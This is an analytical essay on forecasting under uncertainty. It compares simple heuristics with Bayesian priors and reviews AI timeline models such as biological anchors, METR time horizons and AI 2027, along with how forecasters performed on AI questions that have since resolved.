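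The results of Makridakis's fourth competition, M4, published in 2020, are harder to fit into this pattern. The competition compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite it among the contests whose results resembled those of 1979, but the winner was a complex hybrid of a neural network and a standard smoothing method. Ben Taieb and Taylor explain that the top entries trained one model on many series at once. Such a model can have many parameters without overfitting because it learns them from thousands of examples instead of one short history. A flu model could similarly learn from how the disease has spread in different regions.

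Ben Taieb and Taylor also doubt that variance always increases with the number of parameters. Researchers have trained neural networks that fit their training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict new data well. The error of these networks still splits into bias, variance and noise, since that split is a matter of algebra, but a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily have more variance. Counting parameters is therefore not enough to judge a forecast. Ben Taieb and Taylor know of no studies of this effect in forecasting over time.

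Another option is to average the forecasts of several models, so that some of their errors cancel out. Ben Taieb and Taylor cite work on flu in which such combinations consistently beat simple benchmarks. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues doubt that combining models can cope with unexpected shocks. They distinguish between testing a method on new cases from the same population and testing it on a different population, such as the future after a change. The second test is much harder and closer to forecasting the effects of advanced AI.

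They agree with their critics that no type of method is best everywhere. They hold that simple rules tend to do better when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex ones when the situation is stable. In one comparison they cite, economists beat simple rules at predicting government spending, which changes slowly, but did worse than the rules at predicting interest rates, which change faster.

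### Heuristics as extreme priors

The analyst with four schools doesn't have to choose between using her data and ignoring it. She could start from the belief that most tutoring programmes have small effects, and give the true effect a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. Bayes' rule then tells her to multiply the sample average by a weight:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of her prior, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of schools. The weight is 9 / (9 + 25), or about 0.26, so if the four schools gained 8 points on average, she predicts about 2. This shrinkage leaves a squared bias of 4.87 and a variance of 1.75. The total is about 6.6, lower than the 9 she gets by guessing zero and the 25 she gets from the sample average.

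The prior can be stronger or weaker. The next table shows her squared error, leaving out the noise, for two possible truths.

| Standard deviation of the prior | If the true effect is 3 | If the true effect is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the data) | 9 | 100 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 20 |
| Unlimited (use only the data) | 25 | 25 |

Ignoring the data is the same as having an infinitely strong prior, and taking the sample average is the same as having no prior. In both columns, the best result listed comes from a prior whose strength is between these extremes.

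Parpart, Jones and Love proved something similar for well-known heuristics in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). One of these is *tallying*, in which a person counts the clues in favour of each option and chooses the one with more. Ordinary regression gives each clue the weight that best fits past data. A variant called ridge regression looks for the weights b that make this sum as small as possible:

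Σ(actual result − predicted result)² + θ Σb²

The penalty θ discourages large weights and is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the forecaster already knows which way each clue points. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal relative to one another. Only their relative sizes matter when choosing between two options, so in the limit the forecaster just counts clues. With a different prior, which suppresses the overlap between clues, the limit is take-the-best.

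They then varied the strength of the prior on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show that heuristics work, on subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They fitted each model to a random part of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20 datasets, whether they trained the model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Heuristics had looked so good because they were compared with ordinary regression, a weaker model. On house prices, take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100.

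Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well because they resemble a strong prior that suits the environment. This removes one argument against Bayesian methods, because a less-is-more effect shows only that someone gave the data too much weight. Gigerenzer could reply that the result depends on having a suitable prior. In the table above, a prior with a standard deviation of 3 is an excellent choice if the true effect is 3 and a poor one if it is 10. Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strength for each dataset by testing many strengths on cases with known answers. Their proof also takes the list of clues and outcomes as given, so it doesn't help with outcomes that nobody has thought of.

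### What the contests assume

All these contests had repeated cases, a measurable error, and a way to learn which rule fits. AI forecasts vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Flu | AI timelines | A single catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | More than 400 weeks | Many test scores, few major milestones | None |
| Measurable error | Yes | Yes, if the question has clear rules | At most once, perhaps with no one left to measure it |
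| A way to learn which rule fits | Compare rules on past weeks | Possible for forecasts of a few months or years | Only by analogy with other problems |

The statistical argument has some force for AI timelines. A forecaster with a few years of test scores is much like the analyst with four schools, and a model with a dozen guessed parameters may do worse than a line through the recent points. She can test this by forecasting next year's scores both ways and comparing the results. Long-range forecasts are harder to learn from. Even if a hundred people forecast when AI will be able to do every job, there will be only one outcome to score them against, and it may come decades too late to help them choose a method.

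For an unprecedented catastrophe, we can estimate only part of a forecast's error. Suppose twenty careful people study the same subject and give probabilities between 1 and 50 percent. The spread gives some idea of the variance, and a rule such as "always say 5 percent" would remove it. But the bias is the distance from the right answer, and nobody knows whether the right answer is closer to 5 percent or to 40. We therefore can't tell whether the rule would reduce the total error or increase it.

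A good record can also mislead when disasters are rare. The rule that worked for flu would predict no catastrophe this year because there was none last year, and it would be right every year until a catastrophe happened. Gigerenzer uses the story of the turkey and the farmer to warn about Bayes' rule, but a turkey that relied on the latest observation would have been just as confident. Collins similarly notes that an investment strategy can have a high Sharpe ratio because it earns small, steady profits and the record stops before the crash.

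### Choosing a rule without feedback

People who use simple rules to make decisions under uncertainty need a way to choose among them. Neth and Gigerenzer write that using heuristics successfully depends partly on experience. The airline's nine-month limit came from managers who had watched their customers for years. People who know about flu have good reason to prefer last week's figure to last year's, because flu seasons differ a great deal. Katsikopoulos and colleagues say their research aims to map which methods work in which situations, and they do this by running contests between methods.

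Choosing a heuristic does not require all the knowledge that is missing under uncertainty. Someone can see that a situation is changing quickly, or that she has only a few observations, without knowing the probability of anything, and that may be enough to reject a model with fifty parameters. Şimşek's 51 datasets also give her some reason to expect take-the-best to work on a new problem of the same general kind. But this treats the datasets as a reference class, so her confidence depends on whether the new problem belongs in it.

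Knowing that a situation is unstable doesn't tell us which simple rule to use. Two people might both want to avoid elaborate calculations about AI catastrophe. One dismisses warnings about a new technology until something goes wrong, because most such warnings have been false. The other refuses to build anything that nobody has shown to be safe. These rules are equally simple but recommend opposite policies. To choose between them, people have to judge how plausible a catastrophe is, or how much worse one mistake would be than the other. The first judgment is a rough credence, even if nobody attaches a number to it.

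Rationalists choosing a prior for an AI catastrophe need the same kind of judgment as someone choosing a heuristic, and no contest can show that either choice was right. The advantage of a prior of finite strength over a fixed rule is that evidence can correct it. With a prior standard deviation of 3 points, the analyst gives her data a weight of 26 percent after four schools and 90 percent after a hundred, so a poor starting point matters less as she gets more data. But this advantage is small for AI catastrophe because little informative data comes in.

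## Complex models and simple trends in AI timelines

Forecasters have built AI timelines with methods ranging from a 33-parameter simulation to a straight line on a chart. The largest milestones, such as AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, are still in the future, but several of the methods also implied predictions for 2025 and 2026, which people can now compare with what happened.

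### Counting years of failure

A forecaster can start by ignoring almost everything known about AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to someone who knew little more than when work on it began and that nobody had succeeded. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published his report, defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Open Philanthropy dated the start of the field to 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College.

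Davidson treated the search for AGI as a series of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. In the simplest version, every calendar year is one trial. Nobody knows the chance of success in a trial, so the forecaster starts with a prior over it and shifts towards lower values after each failure. An old rule of this kind, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten. Davidson instead let the forecaster choose p, the probability that the first trial succeeds. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m years is then:

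P(success) = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

By 2020, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years without success. The table gives the chance of AGI within 16 years, first without taking those failures into account and then as a forecast for 2036 that does.

| First-trial probability | With no failures yet | After 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 13.9% | 8.9% |

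The failures make little difference when p is 1/1,000, because someone who expects a search to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. The choice of p changes the final answer sixfold. Davidson based his choice on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field had tried to build and mathematical conjectures that people had tried to prove.

Davidson's central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1 and 18 percent. He also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of by the year, which tends to raise the estimate because both have been growing. If the next 16 years contain as much research as the previous 64, and p is 1/300, the chance of success rises from 4.2 to 15 percent.

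A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the research group Epoch AI's illustrated guide to Davidson's report, called the method "useless". He said it makes no sense to speak of a first trial, or to give it a probability that affects all later ones. AI has improved enormously in the past six years, but the formula counts only the failure to build AGI. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the coming year was 1 in 364 after 64 failures, and after six more it is 1 in 370. Davidson left out evidence of progress on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could then revise. The events of 2025 and 2026 therefore hardly test his method, which implied only that AGI probably wouldn't arrive in those years.

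### Anchoring on the brain

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, used much more information. Her 2020 report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, she treated computing power as the main bottleneck, which turned a vague question into one about a measurable quantity. Her method, known as biological anchors, has five steps:

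1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Use biology to estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The lowest anchor is the computation that a brain performs while growing up, which takes about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10²⁴ operations. The highest is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Four others mostly fall between these.
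3. Give each anchor a weight. Cotra put 90 percent on the six together and 10 percent on the possibility that all of them were too low.
4. Forecast how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how fast computing will get cheaper, and how much developers will be willing to spend.
5. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

Cotra assumed roughly that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest project would double every two years until it reached a ceiling. If algorithms take three years to halve the requirement, the three trends together multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.4 a year, and each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 2.7 years. The lowest and highest anchors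 differ by 17 factors of ten, which is about 46 years, or longer if spending reaches its ceiling. The weights in the third step therefore have a large effect on the date.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the results of Cotra's report as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

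In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the method. He wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that the requirements of one are a poor guide to those of the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should have appeared once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought AGI's eventual arrival was predictable, but that forecasters almost never get the timing of a new invention right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Separately, he believed Cotra's dates were too late.

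In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him, but values the method for setting rough limits on the date. Even those limits depend on the inputs. One forecaster recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both accounts may be partly true. When one informed person can move the median by twenty years, the result mainly reflects that person's judgments, although a spreadsheet lets others see them.

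Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and expecting larger models to keep improving. It finds that she was right on most points where others challenged her. But it judges a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, and says most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Some readers disagree, because her definition required economic growth of 20 percent a year and no economy is yet growing at anything like that rate.

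A long-range model can be mostly right about how a technology develops and still give a poor date, because an error in a growth rate accumulates. Suppose a milestone requires a further increase of ten orders of magnitude. At Cotra's combined growth rate it is 27 years away, but at a factor of five a year it is 14. Anyone can check those rates against events within a few years, so this part of her model is easier to correct than the choice of anchors.

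### METR's straight line

A much simpler method appeared in March 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measured each task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns the results into a single number for each model. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, which can be written as:

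P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 percent *time horizon*. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, and on the same curve the 99 percent horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it properly would take a great many very short tasks.

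A horizon of two hours doesn't mean a model works for two hours or can do whatever a professional does in that time. METR compares its human testers to new hires with no knowledge of the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

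METR plotted the horizons against release dates, on a scale where each step upwards doubles the horizon. From 2019 to early 2025 the points lay close to a straight line, so the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR also tried a linear trend and one that rises faster than an exponential, but both fitted worse. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early data would therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The ceiling is an extra parameter, which adds variance, as with the methods in the previous section, and here the data barely constrained it.

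The doubling time has changed since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, reported the same seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the change came from the new set of tasks, which lowered the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, making the trend steeper. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

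The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

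### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent within the year. It supports the date with a simulation of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version of the simulation starts from METR's horizon. Each run samples a doubling time, a horizon that AI would need to reach, and a shape for the curve, and allows for AI speeding up its own development.

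The authors gave substantial weight to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. They expected something like this partly because an AI that could finish any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. Someone who can manage a one-year project also probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

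If the first doubling on such a curve takes five months, the second takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on. All the doublings together take 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. The next table shows how many months it takes to reach two possible targets.

| Starting horizon and target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 percent faster |
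|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one working month | 47 | 31 |
| 15 minutes to ten working years | 81 | 41 |
| 15 seconds to one working month | 76 | 40 |
| 15 seconds to ten working years | 111 | 45 |

With steady doubling, an AI that starts out sixty times less capable reaches a given target two and a half years later. On the superexponential curve, the delay is nine months for the first target and four months for the second. For a forecaster who uses this curve, the choice of its shape largely determines the forecast date, and measurements of what AI can do today matter much less.

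This curve was a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Titotal is a pseudonymous computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but he could read the simulation's roughly 300 lines of code. He wanted a strong theoretical reason for the curve, or a good match with past data, before anyone made decisions based on it. Other readers were struck by his finding that some of the most important parameters had no error bars. *The practical value of flawed models* admires the critique, and its writer had earlier experimented with the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

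*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with the past. The AI 2027 forecasters called their simulation the least bad model available, and said that publishing a flawed model shows people where an estimate comes from and lets them criticise it. This is a fair defence of publication, and titotal's critique is evidence for it, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the date. One commenter on a draft of the critique made his own forecast from METR's data and got a median of 2030, with less than 10 percent on 2027.

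The authors revised the simulation in June 2025 and later replaced it with the larger AI Futures Model, which has the same sensitivity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the larger model. One of them controls whether the horizon grows superexponentially, and changing it alone could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model that METR's paper proposes has 8 parameters and gives about 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research. It is easier to understand, but nobody can yet say whether it is more accurate.

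### What happened in 2025 and 2026

METR's trend line gives the clearest predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. The table extends the line from there using the original doubling time of seven months and a faster one of four months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, METR noted in its first report that the doubling time since 2024 might be as short as three to five months, but had only six data points to support this.

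| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | About 40 hours, on new tasks |

The four-month line did remarkably well, while the seven-month line was too low by a factor of five after 21 months. The four-month line adapted faster because it ignored five years of older data that had become misleading, which is a kind of less-is-more effect. But a forecaster in early 2025 would have had to choose that line based on six data points. If she had chosen a three-month doubling time from METR's range, she would have predicted 128 hours for November 2026, and with five months, only 18.

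The estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks METR had. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

AI 2027 overestimated the early pace of AI progress. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, a reader noted that the scenario's chart showed an 80 percent time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Another pointed out that AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85 percent on a well-known coding test by the end of August, when the best score was about 75 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a change they had expected to take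 a year took about eighteen months. In July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75 percent.

On another measure, the scenario may have been too slow. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of AI 2027. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers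 can't check it, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters who reasoned about the causes of progress also had mixed results. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025 as companies expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with the horizon perhaps reaching eight hours by August. It reached a little over two hours. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. By November 2026, METR's chart showed no sign of a slowdown. Both arguments were sensible, but in each case extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate so far.

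Biological anchors can't be scored in the same way, since Cotra gave transformative AI only a 10 percent chance by 2031 and it could still arrive in 2052. Her method has lost support because of how fast AI is improving, but that speed is weaker evidence against it than a missed date would be.

### Tasks that a computer can't mark

The four-month line successfully predicted METR's measure, but that doesn't show that it predicted what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. He infers an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 from benchmark scores. His central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's data is about 9 minutes. He also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more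 slowly from June to October than the charts suggest.

Part of this gap may come from the comparison. Naam converted his 26.7 hours from a general index of test scores, and he acknowledges an objection that some tasks in the company data may have been impossible, which would lower the measured horizon however capable the AI is. But METR's own results also suggest such a gap. In earlier work, it found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November study, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

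The difference matters because most timelines are about general research or all white-collar work. Extending METR's trend line to those milestones assumes that AI's ability on messy tasks will keep pace with its ability on tidy ones, or at least that the gap will stay constant. Naam's data suggest that the gap is growing, though they cover only a few months at two companies.

### A heuristic or an input?

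People who rely on METR's trend line usually combine it with other evidence. They therefore seldom use it as a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense, which would mean ignoring that evidence.

Cotra (2026) gives a clear example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the longest horizon on record was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that recent growth was faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. The figure for November is close to the top of her range.

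Cotra's adjustment improved on the long-run trend but was too small. A cruder forecast that extended only the points since 2024 would have come closer. That doesn't show she was wrong to adjust, since a result near the 80th percentile should happen fairly often, and this was a single forecast. Readers could also use her range to judge how surprising the result was, which they couldn't do with a trend line alone.

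Greenblatt used the trend in much the same way. He calculated doubling times of about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not as fast as it might have been, and revised his timeline. In Bayesian terms, the evidence favoured a hypothesis that predicted two hours over one that predicted eight.

The AI Futures Project has gone furthest in combining the two approaches. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues applied a form of Bayes' rule by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. They also made several simpler extrapolations of when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the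 best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date, but Lifland and colleagues found that this date moved later when they also required the simulations to show a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. They were relying on a small and unusual subset of their simulations. When a model gives an event less than a 4 percent chance and the event seems to happen, the model's parameters may have had rare values, or the model may have left something out. Filtering the simulations allows only for the first explanation. The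 person with two theories of AI behaviour and a vague "something else" faced the same difficulty after a surprise. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

The simple extrapolations are not independent checks either. Several of them use data from the same company and assume that its recent acceleration is real. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates will move together.

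### Which line, and how far?

A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose which quantity to extend. In November 2026, METR's line implied that the horizon would rise from one working week to about ten over the following year. In the same month, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead extended the acceleration of research and found that if it compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. The two calculations differ in whether they assume the growth rate will stay the same or keep rising, as did the ordinary and superexponential curves in AI 2027.

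She must also choose a milestone. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows when the line reaches each of three possible requirements for automating AI research.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years | July 2029 | February 2032 |

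She cannot determine which row to use by measuring today's AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of revised judgments about the doubling time and the horizon required.

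By comparison, errors in measuring the horizon have little effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would shift a date by four months. The reanalysis couldn't rule out a more serious bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times would be too short by an amount that grows with difficulty, which would change the slope of the trend.

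Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that region the relation is close to a straight line, which gives some support to extrapolation. But few of the tasks take a person more than a day, and the forecasts concern projects that take months or years.

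In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began to favour a different quantity, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. The forecaster estimates how quickly that gain doubles and extends the trend. She no longer has to say how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish, but she must say how large a speed-up would amount to automation and decide how far to trust programmers' own reports of how much faster they work.

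## How forecasters did on AI questions that have been settled

Hundreds of people have given explicit probabilities for how fast AI would improve, and some of their questions now have answers. Their record bears on the rationalist claim that stating probabilities helps people find out when they are wrong. The same events bear on a broad claim Gigerenzer made, without probabilities, about what AI can and can't do.

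### Calibration and scoring rules

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good. If a forecaster says there is a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, her probability may still have been right, so checking her calibration takes many such forecasts.

Good calibration isn't enough to make her useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Contests therefore use scores that also depend on how well people tell wet days from dry ones. The best known is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores as follows:

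- If the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- If it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting what she believes. If her credence is q and she reports p, her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report doesn't affect the last term, so the total is lowest when p equals q. Without the squaring, she would have a reason to exaggerate. With a credence of 70 percent, she would expect to miss by 0.42 on average if she said 70 percent, but by only 0.30 if she said 100 percent.

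### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of this kind on dangers to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). *Superforecasters* are people who were unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly about world politics. Some questions were due to be settled within two years, while others, including one on human extinction, ran to 2100.

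Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of similar people and in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better. They couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on distant questions they scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. This gives people a reason to work out what other careful people will say, whether or not it is true.

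The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on particular tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had put on what happened.

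| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent. This comparison is harsh on the forecasters because the surprising outcome occurred in all four cases. Always answering 50 percent would have done much worse than they did on the many questions about events that did not happen.

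It is also unclear how many separate mistakes the table shows. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If the outcomes were so closely linked that they nearly always happened together, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the figure for the olympiad alone. The table is therefore closer to one surprise than to four. The participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

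The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies, and a general habit of assuming that the world changes slowly would not explain both errors. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups expected machines to capture 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

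### Against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical public forecaster would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

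Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend.

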